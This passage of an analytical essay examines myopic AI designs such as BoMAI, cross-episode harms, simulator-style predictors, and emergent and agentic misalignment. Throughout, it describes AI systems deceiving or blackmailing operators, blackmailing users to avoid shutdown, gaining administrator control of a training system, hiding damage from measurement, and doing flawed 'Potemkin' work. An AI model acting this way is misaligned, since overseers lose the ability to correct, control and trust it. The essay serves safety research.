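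Cohen and colleagues achieve this by penalising memory. Each world-model has a limited memory of ℓ cells that it can use during an episode, and an unlimited one that it can use only between episodes. The prior weight of a model is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. (The 2021 version also penalises complicated programs.) A model in which the outside world stands still during the episode can put off all calculations about it until the episode is over. A model in which the current reward depends on outside events has to work them out before it can predict the reward, which should take more cells. If it needs 20 more and β is 0.5, its prior weight is about a million times smaller. With β at 0.1, the factor is 10²⁰.

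### Learning from a mentor

An agent also has to try unfamiliar actions in order to learn. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 online post about an early version of the design, Cohen explained that an agent which explored by itself might try killing everyone just to check whether this had some useful effect. BoMAI therefore hands some whole episodes to a human mentor, who chooses the actions in its place. The chance of this happening in a given episode is

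p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant and the information gain is how much the agent expects the episode to change its beliefs about the world and the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if p is the chance that the agent calls on its mentor in a given episode, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite, because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. The chance therefore can't stay at 1%, which would add 0.0001 to the sum every episode forever. It could be 1/i in episode i, so the agent might keep calling on its mentor, but more and more rarely. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to earn far more.

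### The theorem and its assumptions

In plain words, the safety theorem states that if the memory penalty is severe enough, the agent will almost certainly reach a point after which it never again sees any use in gaining power outside the room. The formal statement uses the idea of a benign world-model, one whose predicted rewards correspond to something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The theorem is

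lim(β→0) P[there is an episode i₀ such that ν̂(i) is benign for all i > i₀] = 1

where ν̂(i) is the world-model the agent plans with in episode i.

The proof first shows that, as evidence accumulates, the agent's chosen model becomes almost perfectly accurate about the results of what the agent actually does. It then shows that if β is small enough, the chosen model probably ends up using no more memory during episodes than a perfectly accurate one. Finally, it assumes that any accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that, so the chosen model must be benign.

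The proof depends most heavily on this last assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simple test environments and found the smallest neural network that performed above the median in each. The networks were 8 to 20 units wide for environments described by two or three numbers, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for the two described by 24 numbers. This suggests that larger environments take more memory to model. But the proof requires that a model of the room take more memory when it also includes the outside world, and the experiment didn't test that. They present the data only as a first check.

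The theorem also assumes that the room stays sealed, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that the true world-model is among those the agent considers. To meet the last condition, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could run it. When a commenter on Cohen's post asked how the agent would avoid simulating beings that suffer, Cohen agreed that it would need an added safeguard. The proof that the model becomes benign would work with any way of choosing actions. The mentor is there so that the agent can become competent without dangerous experiments.

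### Before the limit

The theorem does not specify when episode i₀ occurs, and before then the agent may plan with a world-model in which outside power is useful. One commenter pointed out that an agent that acts on this belief also tests it, so it would eventually stop anyway. A guarantee about the limit could therefore hold even if the agent first made several dangerous attempts to gain outside power. Cohen replied that he had looked for a proof that doesn't rely on the agent learning from such attempts.

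Letting the mentor run all the early episodes might not close the gap. Cohen noted of the early version that the agent's model might become accurate about the agent's choices only after the agent had started making them, so having the mentor run more episodes first could postpone the risky period.

Cohen and colleagues also argue informally that the early period is safe. The agent should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, since the mentor can demonstrate this many times. That belief is enough to make plans involving the outside world pointless, and the agent should form it long before it knows enough about that world, which it never observes directly, to make a dangerous plan.

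This is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge. It is less convincing for a language model, which would enter the room already trained on a great deal of text about computers, people and institutions. It might be able to plan in detail before learning what the door does.

### The operator inside the room

The agent earns reward for being convincing, and nothing in the design stops it from deceiving the operator. Cohen and colleagues accept this but don't consider it dangerous, because people can discover the faulty answer and adjust the set-up. They suggest asking for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next, so that the operator becomes a better judge. The researcher Wei Dai objected in the comments that the second answer would also be optimised to sound good, so the operator would need a counter-argument to it, and so on through a rapidly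 growing tree of arguments.

The door rule gives the agent a reason to keep the operator in the room. Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the agent correctly says yes, the operator will leave and the agent will earn nothing more. If the episode has ten steps, each worth a reward of up to 1, an honest "yes" might earn 1 in total, while a false "no" might earn 10. Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, and Cohen agreed that this was possible. The agent could then get the full reward for saying yes, if the operator remembered to enter it before leaving.

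The agent might also manipulate the operator more drastically. Dai thought it more than 90% likely that, given enough exchanges of enough length, the best way to earn reward would be to do something like hypnotize the operator or give them a world view that made them generous. Another commenter concluded that the agent would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be harder than most tasks, and proposed that a second person watch the operator and be able to end the episode.

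The same commenter argued that an agent that can easily manipulate the operator gets its reward that way and has no need to break out of the room, so making the operator harder to manipulate may make breaking out the easier route. Cohen replied that the safety comes from the walls, not from the operator's weakness, but accepted that the commenter would be right if the walls could fail. So they mostly disagree about whether anyone could build a room that holds a very capable agent.

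Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This seems right for an open threat, but it works less well when the operator doesn't realise they are helping the agent cause damage. To rule that out, they would have to discard everything they had learned in the episode, including the answer they came for.

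### Answers that people carry out

An answer can also do damage when people act on it, even if the agent doesn't want that result. Suppose the operator asks for a cheap way to make a chemical, and the cheapest method contaminates the groundwater after ten years. If the operator can't spot the problem, the agent proposes that method, just as the myopic agent deleted the customer records. A commenter on Cohen's post made a similar point about a wind farm plan that upsets the local ecology, and added that the program would have stopped by the time anyone noticed.

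The objection is harder to answer when people want to use the AI for something very ambitious. In a comment on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a design for a nanosystem (a molecular-scale machine) has to produce effects over a long period, even if the system that wrote it is short-sighted. The sealed room limits what the agent has reason to aim for, but the finished design may still be dangerous.

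Cohen conceded that nobody can rule out side effects, since effects on the outside world are the only reason to use the system, but he argued that extreme outcomes are unlikely unless something is steering towards them. Dai still objected that an idea the agent developed to win over one operator might also spread widely and do lasting harm to people's values.

Cohen's defence is fairly strong against outcomes that need many unlikely steps, such as a takeover, but much weaker against ordinary damage like the contaminated groundwater, which the cheapest solution often causes. Outside experts could review each answer before anyone used it. They would give their verdict after the agent received its reward, so it would gain nothing by misleading them. An argument that fooled the operator might still fool the experts.

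Cohen and colleagues offer two variants meant to produce answers that are correct as well as convincing. In one, two agents debate inside the room, and both lose if the door opens early. The other rewards the agent for improving the operator's predictions. After the conversation, the operator forecasts some event, and the agent's reward is the forecast's logarithmic score. Raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 for an event that happens improves the score from −0.69 to −0.11. The agent predicts the results from a log of past events that it treats as beyond its influence, so it has no incentive to rig them. Without the room, it would still have a reason to replace the operator with a better forecaster.

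### Present agents and the price of isolation

Most AI agents now in use work under nearly opposite conditions.

| | BoMAI | Coding agent with network access |
|---|---|---|
| What it can affect before its reward is final | the operator and the room | any system its access reaches |
| Other copies | none within reach | may share tools, storage or a score |
| After the episode | only the operator's memory and notes leave | programs it started may keep running |
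| Who acts on its output | people, after the reward | often the agent itself |

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists requirements for testing a dangerous AI safely, including blocking unintended channels, resetting the hardware after each test and preventing parallel tests from communicating. It warns that disconnecting a computer from the internet is not enough, partly because developers may reconnect it to get around a technical problem. The agents in the Hugging Face incident broke the rule about parallel tests when they set up their message board.

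Babcock and colleagues also describe role-play experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded people to release him even though doing so would lose them money. BoMAI handles this danger well, because a myopic agent that persuaded someone to release it would forfeit the rest of its reward.

Developers could use part of the design for some current work. A coding agent could work on a sealed copy of a project and receive its final score before any code left the machine. Its code could still be faulty, but attacking an outside server would not raise its score. This wouldn't work for an agent that has to book flights or repair a live website, because it must affect the outside world before anyone can judge the result.

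Even a practical version of BoMAI could do only tasks that someone can score inside the room. A machine could replace the operator for some of them. Cohen's example is a device that builds a protein from the agent's instructions and measures how the protein behaves, though he noted that this would make the quality of the walls even more important. The researcher Paul Christiano objected that users with harder questions would get answers that only look good, and that people with less restricted AI advisers would soon outcompete them.

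Another commenter predicted that owners would face strong pressure to switch the safeguards off. Cohen thought they would resist if they believed that removing them would wipe out humanity, and added that his design doesn't make the pressure worse. The latter point is true, but it gives no reason to expect companies to adopt the design. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an online essay, claims that the largest AI companies have no interest in systems that are safe because of their limits. Babcock and colleagues expected developers to reject containment that severely reduces an AI's usefulness, and called for research into forms that limit usefulness less but still reduce the risk.

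## Small harms that add up over many short episodes

An agent that does little damage in any one episode can still do a lot over thousands of them. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent +1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that always presses it scores +1 in the first episode and 1 − 10 = −9 in every later one, so its total after 100 episodes is −890. If it had never pressed the button, its total would be 0.

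Each press is still the agent's best choice at the time. By the second episode, the −10 from the first press has arrived and the agent can't undo it. It can press and score −9, or refrain and score −10. More experience doesn't help, because pressing scores one point more than refraining in every episode. If the −10 fell on somebody else, the agent would score +1 every time and its record would look perfect.

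Harm can build up across episodes in three ways. Small harms from each episode may add up. One episode may change the users or the training data that later episodes start from. Or the separate choices of many agents may combine into a result that none of them aimed at.

Small harms that add up are easy to overlook because people usually judge one task at a time. Suppose a coding agent skips some documentation to finish sooner, and a maintainer later loses two minutes as a result. No reviewer would reject a program over two minutes, but if this happens on 3,000 tasks a week, the company loses 100 hours of work each week. Confirmation steps and backups don't help much because no single action is bad enough to need them.

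### When one episode changes the next

A recommender system, which chooses the posts or products that a user sees, can change the people it serves. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A recommender rewarded for how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those whose tastes are hard to guess.

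A myopic recommender has no motive to change its users for a benefit that comes later. It may still change them by accident, and it has no motive to avoid doing so. If something outside the agent selects for the behavior that causes these changes, that behavior can become regular.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple prediction task. A learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best prediction on any single step is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error now, but reduces its error on the next step by the other number's whole variance, which could be 1.

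Learners trained in the ordinary way ignored this opportunity. The researchers then added the outer loop from their prisoner's dilemma experiment, which replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. In large populations, a few learners happened to predict above 0.5 and scored better later. They spread because the outer loop rewarded behaviour that improved scores across steps.

The researchers found a similar effect in a toy simulation of a news recommender, where showing people an article increases their interest in the topic and people who dislike what they see use the service less. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner but also changed their users more. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The users also changed without the outer loop, because the simulation had those reactions built in. The loop increased the change only among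 recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a weak system might pass a test for this problem that a stronger one would fail.

A company that repeatedly kept whichever version of its recommender had the best monthly figures would be running an outer loop of its own. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

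Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (user count from Scimex, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*). Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used the platform more and adopted more conservative positions, particularly in their policy priorities, while those who switched away from it barely changed. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with.

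People will disagree about whether this shift is a harm, and the experiment doesn't show how far ahead X's algorithm optimizes. It does show that a feed can change users in ways that last after they stop using it, and a reward based on one session's engagement would not count those changes.

The kind of change a feedback loop will cause is also hard to predict. In a simulation based on Amazon purchases, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, 2025) found that each person's purchases became more varied while overall demand concentrated on a few popular items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated a similar loop on several datasets and found that each person's choices became less varied over time.

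### How a rewarded habit reached later models

Feedback can also pass through training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to check for those too. The team found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

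Several months later, OpenAI traced most of the goblin mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The reward meant to encourage its playful style had tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin, a pattern OpenAI found in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

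The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality as in answers with it. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the company found similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

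Each answer that mentioned goblins earned its reward immediately, and the habit passed to later models because the developers reused those answers. No model needed to plan for its successors to talk about goblins. OpenAI's account is a retrospective investigation, not a controlled experiment, but the mechanism would work equally well for a harmful habit.

In a more serious case that Rogero describes, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system during training for over two months in 2026, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access and repaired the flaws, then continued the training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Rogero argues that training on successful exploits had reinforced the habit of looking for them. If so,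 repairing the flaws couldn't remove that habit.

### Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices

Agents can also harm people together without communicating or intending to. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers whose algorithms experiment with prices to find the most profitable one. Each algorithm ignores the other seller and treats any effect of the rival's price as random noise. The number of units a seller sells is

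0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price)

and production costs nothing. If both sellers understood the market and competed, each would charge 0.40. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 0.80. The formula gives these profits for a seller that chooses between the two prices.

| Own price | Profit if the rival charges 0.40 | Profit if the rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
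| 0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

The lower price earns more whatever the rival does, so we might expect each algorithm to discover this and charge 0.40. But that requires a seller to try a low price while its rival charges a high one, and the algorithms may rarely do so. In its simplest form, the algorithm chooses the price with the highest value of

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the current period and n is the number of times it has tried that price. The second term makes the algorithm return occasionally to prices that it has rarely used.

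Hansen and colleagues prove that if demand has no random variation and there are just two prices, both sellers charge the same price in every period from the third onwards, because their records match and the same records lead to the same choice. Each seller then earns 0.192 whenever it charges 0.80 and 0.144 whenever it charges 0.40. Each therefore underestimates how much the higher price puts customers off, because it is keeping them only because its rival is equally expensive. The share of periods in which either seller charges the lower price falls towards zero.

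Random variation in demand makes the sellers' records differ, so they experiment at different times and learn that undercutting is profitable. In the main simulations, the sellers chose from 91 prices for 2 million periods. The table shows results for the last 1,000 periods, with signal strength measured relative to the random noise.

| Signal relative to noise | Median price | Runs where the two prices differed by less than a cent |
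|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

If both sellers charged the full monopoly price, customers would pay twice the competitive price and buy a third less. A small change to the algorithm prevented this. Each seller picked a random price 1% of the time and otherwise used the price with the best record, and the median price stayed at about 0.41 regardless of the noise.

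These algorithms aren't strictly myopic, since they experiment now to earn more over the whole run. But they don't plan against each other or threaten to punish price cuts, and they have no information that a rival exists. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices with a simpler method, in which sellers estimate demand and then charge whatever price looks best. The sellers' prices become correlated even though they experiment independently. Other set-ups give competitive prices, including one cited in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) where sellers ignore their rivals, so the outcome depends on the details of how sellers learn.

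Evidence from real markets is consistent with the idea but doesn't isolate this mechanism. Hansen and colleagues examined 830 products on Amazon and found that the top two sellers charged more, relative to other sellers, when demand for the product seemed steady. They couldn't observe the sellers' algorithms or costs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes research on German petrol stations, where profit margins in local markets with two competitors rose after both adopted pricing software, but not after only one did.

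Each of these sellers is making a mistake, unlike an agent that presses the button. A seller that charges 0.80 against a rival at 0.80 earns 0.192, but a better learner would find that it could earn 0.256 by cutting its price to 0.53. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses how regulators could test for such mistakes one seller at a time, by checking whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its usual prices with another. An agent that presses the button would pass this test, because pressing earns the most in every episode.

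### Potemkin work

Small faults do the most damage when people rely on many pieces of work at once. In an essay for Redwood Research, Mallen worries about "Potemkin work", which looks good but has faults where nobody checks. An AI that only wants to score well has a reason to do well on whatever people check, but no reason to take care over the rest. If it is used for research, each report may look fine while the research as a whole becomes unreliable.

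Suppose a plan to keep a powerful AI under control depends on 20 separate analyses, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that reviewers missed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all 20 analyses are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the reviewers might trust every analysis and still be wrong about the plan.

Mallen expects this to hurt safety research more than research that makes AIs more capable. A developer can run an experiment and see whether a model's test scores improve, but checking an argument about how future systems will behave is much harder. Developers could therefore automate most capability research while the safety research done by the same AIs remained poor. They might then trust a bad safety plan, or not know whether to trust it.

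As Mallen acknowledges, an AI may do sloppy work because it lacks good habits for tasks that nobody could grade during its training, not because it wants to score well. He also notes that sloppiness could help if it slowed AI development and people used the extra time to do the safety work themselves.

One reply is that all research contains errors, which review, replication and further work gradually correct. Correction should be easier in one respect with myopic agents than with schemers, because a myopic agent gains nothing from a flaw surviving after its episode ends. A schemer might sabotage the reviewers' tools or plant flaws that support each other.

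Whether correction keeps up depends on how quickly people find the flaws. If agents add a new hidden flaws each month, and reviewers find a fraction f of all outstanding flaws, the number outstanding before each review settles at

a / f

If 100 new flaws are introduced each month, the number of undetected flaws levels off at 200 if reviewers find half of them each month, but at 2,000 if they find only a twentieth. Safety research may be closer to the second case, because some of its conclusions can be properly tested only when developers deploy a dangerous system.

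The goblin case is evidence both for and against relying on review and iteration. OpenAI found the cause, removed the faulty reward and filtered its training data, so ordinary investigation worked. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the goblin habit. The fault was also unusually easy to find, because anyone can count how often a model writes "goblin". Nobody can search for an unjustified assumption in the same way. Review and iteration therefore seem to work well for products that people can test repeatedly, but poorly for safety plans that have to work the first time.

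### Charging an agent for later harm

Developers could penalize a myopic agent in advance for the average harm its actions cause, as in the example of the deleted folder. With a penalty of 10 for each press of the button, the agent would not press it. It would still be myopic, because the penalty is final before the episode ends.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested a penalty for shifting users' preferences, using simulated users. Without the penalty, the recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences users had after it influenced them, but −0.08 by the preferences they started with. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. The company would lose about 30% of its measured success, while users would get much more of what they originally wanted. Designers still have to decide which changes to penalise, and Krueger and colleagues point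 out that we don't want to stop good arguments from changing people's minds.

The right charge is hard to set because the obvious experiment may not reveal the harm. According to Scimex, earlier studies, including a collaboration with Meta, switched off users' algorithmic feeds and found little effect on political attitudes. The X experiment suggests that switching a feed off can miss an influence that has already had its effect. A developer who relied on such a test might set the charge at zero. Similarly, an experiment that gave pricing software to only one petrol station in each town might find no harm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) adds that short-term measures often overlook how a recommender adapts after people intervene.

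A fixed penalty also gives the agent no reason to be careful, because it loses 10 for every press, even if it has found a way to press that harms nobody. Developers could instead wait, measure the actual damage and subtract that from the reward. But the reward would then depend on what happened in the next episode. The two episodes would become one, and an agent with single-episode myopia would have a reason to care about the whole period.

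It would also have a reason to interfere with the measurement. Suppose the agent can spend 0.5 points of effort on hiding the damage, and this works with probability q. Pressing and hiding then pays when

1 − 0.5 − 10(1 − q) > 0, that is, when q > 95%.

Under the fixed charge, hiding the damage would only waste effort. The delayed charge makes the agent more careful if it can't hide the damage, but may make it more deceptive if it can.

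The problem grows if one measure covers many agents. A company might survey its users once a year and adjust the rewards of thousands of agents based on the results. Part of every agent's reward would then depend on the same survey, so the agents would have a common interest in making it look good. The company's attempt to prevent many small harms would have created the large, long episode it wanted to avoid. Mallen sees some value in rewarding AIs for long-term results, but he warns that gaming these measures could be more catastrophic and that the measures could make AIs easier for outsiders to manipulate over long periods. He recommends that long-term rewards make up less than half of an AI's incentives.

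As a compromise, developers could use later measurements only to set the charge for future episodes, never to revise an old reward. A strictly myopic agent gains nothing by influencing those measurements. The risk returns if developers also keep the versions with the highest total reward. A version that happened to hide its damage would face lower charges later, so it would score better and spread, just as the learners in the prediction task did. Developers would therefore have to choose between versions in some other way, such as by independently checking the damage each one caused.

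## Short-sighted text predictors that write for far-sighted characters

Unlike the agents in earlier sections, which all sought a score, a language model that only predicts text may have no aim beyond the next word. But it may be writing the words of a character who plans years ahead. If a person or a tool acts on those words, the character's plan moves forward even though the model has no plans.

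### The predictor and the character

Developers begin training a language model by showing it existing text and scoring its prediction of each next token. Nobody can change text that is already written, so this training can't reward the model for making later tokens easier to predict. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) assume a predictor that is myopic in this sense and makes each prediction as accurate as it can. They write that such a predictor would never seize the world's computers to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would.

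Suppose a model receives the diary of a dishonest bookkeeper. On Monday she opened a second bank account, and on Tuesday she raised the limit on payments that need no signature. For Wednesday, the model gives a 70% chance to a transfer of £9,000 into the new account and 30% to a day of ordinary work. These predictions may be accurate, and the model gains nothing from the theft. The transfer would harm nobody in a novel, but if software connected to the company's bank picks an entry according to these probabilities and carries it out, there is a 70% chance that the money moves.

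The software then adds the transfer to the diary and calls the model again. The most likely next entry is now one where she hides what she did. The theft continues over several days, even though the model never predicts beyond the next entry, because the diary preserves the plan between calls.

Some researchers call a model like this a simulator. Its training gives it no preference between the bookkeeper and the auditor who catches her, and it can write both characters in one story. A character may disappear when the scene changes. How well a character plans depends on the model's ability, not on the time horizon of the model's own objective, so a better predictor can write a more capable schemer.

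Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of chatbots as playing roles. In a guessing game, a chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same clues.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues hoped to use predictors for difficult work such as AI safety research. They compare the training text to the output of a camera pointed at the world. A prompt specifies words that the camera has recorded, and the model infers what kind of world would produce them. For example, if we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that the treasure was there yesterday.

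Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution existed, which is probably how such an article would begin. When the title also presented the article as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research organisation, the model produced text claiming to offer a full solution. The new prompt had changed which author the model was predicting, but nobody could tell whether the text was the best solution the model could produce.

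More ambitious requests make a human author less likely. If H is the chance that people would produce the requested document and M is the chance that a hidden, malign AI would, then the chance that the AI wrote it is

M / (H + M)

In this table, the numbers are invented and M is always one in a million.

| Requested document | Chance that people produce it | Chance that the author is the AI |
|---|---|---|
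| A competent survey | 1 in 10 | 0.001% |
| A major advance | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| A complete solution | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |

A predictor that follows this reasoning would write half of its "complete solutions" as a malign AI would. That AI might include a flaw that helps it gain power once people use the solution. An accurate prediction would contain the flaw, even though the predictor isn't trying to help the AI gain power.

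Asking for research from the future has a similar problem, because the future may contain many powerful AIs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider it highly unsafe to ask a predictor to predict itself or another AI. Developers do something close to this when they have a model write the text that follows a label such as "AI" in a conversation.

A predictor can be dangerous without being superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues remark that we shouldn't trust a person who was trying their best to act like a malign superintelligence. Similarly, a weak model imitating such an AI might not reproduce its cleverest plan, but it could still give bad advice on purpose.

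### The case that imitating people is safe

Michael Cohen, who helped to design BoMAI, is much less worried about predictors that learn from people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that training an advanced system to imitate humans pushes it away from gaining total control over humanity and then letting humanity die out, because doing so would be a terrible imitation. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it.

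They also answer the objection that an imitator might continue a story about an AI that takes over the world. They argue that the imitator would have no reason to think it was in such a story unless someone set one up, since its data really comes from people on Earth. If someone did set one up, the imitator would write what a human author would write. Human authors can describe a takeover in outline but don't know how to carry one out, so writing the story would not lead to a takeover even if the document were connected to the internet.

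This is a good argument against accidental human extinction, which is all Cohen and Hutter set out to rule out. It does little to rule out harms like the bookkeeper's, because people do know how to steal £9,000 and hide it. They also know how to write blackmail letters and break into computers.

Another objection is that a model able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which might pursue its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner needs a goal and a list of possible actions, and then only outputs a plan. If the plan involves sending emails, somebody still has to send them. They add that a planner used to help with predictions has never observed its choices affecting anything outside the computation, so it has no reason to model such effects. This reply is convincing for a planner hidden inside a predictor that only outputs text. However, an agent with an email account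 can send the emails itself when a plan appears in the text, so giving a predictor that access removes much of the protection against a harmful character.

The argument also depends on how well the system imitates. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being something its human model would never do. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such departure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most departures would be harmless slips, but an unfamiliar prompt could make them more common and more serious. In an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen and Hutter proved a limit on this risk for an imitator that can ask the person for help. If an event would be unlikely with the person acting throughout, its likelihood with the imitator acting has an upper bound. The requests for help also quickly become rarer.

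Most chatbots and agents are no longer pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that pay a penalty for straying from a predictive model. For an agent that always chooses a given action in some situation, the usual penalty is

β × ln(1/p)

where p is the probability that the predictive model gives the action and β sets the penalty's strength. If a trusted person would never take the action, p should be 0 and the penalty infinite. But a cautious predictor in an unfamiliar situation might put p at 1 in 1,000. With β at 0.1, the penalty is then only about 0.69, so the agent would take the action for an extra reward of 1. The predictor's honest uncertainty about people gives the agent room to do things that people would not do.

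Many fast copies can do far more work than the people they imitate. For example, they could write more fraudulent letters than any human could, though each letter may look perfectly human. There is also little historical evidence of what an ordinary person would do with that much power. However, many imitators with different users would probably compete and restrain each other, so no single one would suddenly gain control. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion therefore seems most secure for a slow, closely supervised imitator that learned only from people, and least secure for a large group of agents with tools and further training.

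### Harmful characters from narrow training

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can change a model's character more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

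A model that infers characters from their actions would behave this way. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious, and expects a malicious assistant to secretly write insecure code half the time and an ordinary one to do so 1% of the time. One example of secretly insecure code raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code, both assistants would write it, so the probability would stay at 1%.

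Training could also produce this result without any inference about characters, for instance by strengthening a general tendency to do harm that also produces insecure code. The control with the security class shows that the apparent intention matters, which is consistent with both explanations. Neither explanation requires the model to plan ahead during training.

Documents about an AI can also influence how a model acts, even if they contain no examples of the behaviour. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, an online research note from April 2026, summarises several such studies. In one by Hu and others, a model trained on documents about Claude cheating to get rewards cheated more itself. The effect shrank after ordinary chatbot training but did not disappear.

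### Does a chatbot predict its character?

If a chatbot is only predicting its official character, it should reproduce that character's mistakes even when it has learned the truth. The research note tests this on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers trained it on about 20,000 invented documents that attributed a false belief to Qwen3 and also stated the truth. They asked it 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the fact itself, and repeated them under different system prompts (instructions a model receives before a conversation).

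A pure predictor should state the falsehood when its prompt identifies it as Qwen3, but not when the prompt identifies it as Claude. A model that has Qwen3's values, including helpfulness, should tell the truth in both cases.

For most harmless errors, such as a mistake about an obscure point of biochemistry, the model behaved partly as a text predictor would. It stated the falsehood more often as Qwen3 than as Claude, and most often when the prompt told it to role-play Qwen3. It stated falsehoods much less often when they could hurt somebody, such as a false belief about when a toxic gas can form. Although the model learned that Qwen3 held these dangerous beliefs, it seldom acted on them. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model did not adopt the false belief.

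In another test, the model learned facts from 2025 and also learned that Qwen3's knowledge ended in 2024. The table shows how often it then declined to answer questions about 2025 because of the cut-off.

| System prompt | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| "You are Claude" | 2% |
| "You are Qwen3" | 5% |
| Role-play Qwen3 | 17% |

A model that fully predicted an ignorant Qwen3 would have refused nearly every time. The researchers conclude that Qwen3-32B can mostly be described as just being its character, though some of its behaviour resembles prediction. They acknowledge that even "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to play Qwen3. A reader objected that chatbot training probably suppresses false statements directly, so personality traits would make a cleaner test.

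These results matter for myopia because one network could contain both a short-sighted predictor and a far-sighted character. If chatbot training gradually merges the two, the predictor's short-sightedness is less reassuring, and the important question is whether the character cares about the future. Anthropic considers it an open question whether anything outside the Assistant, the character its chatbot training shapes, also acts with purposes of its own.

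### Agents that work against their operators

Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where an agent pursues its own motivation against its user's instructions. In experiments it reported in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for further failures in simulated workplaces. They ran each scenario 20 times per model after adjusting it until some model misbehaved, so the rates don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

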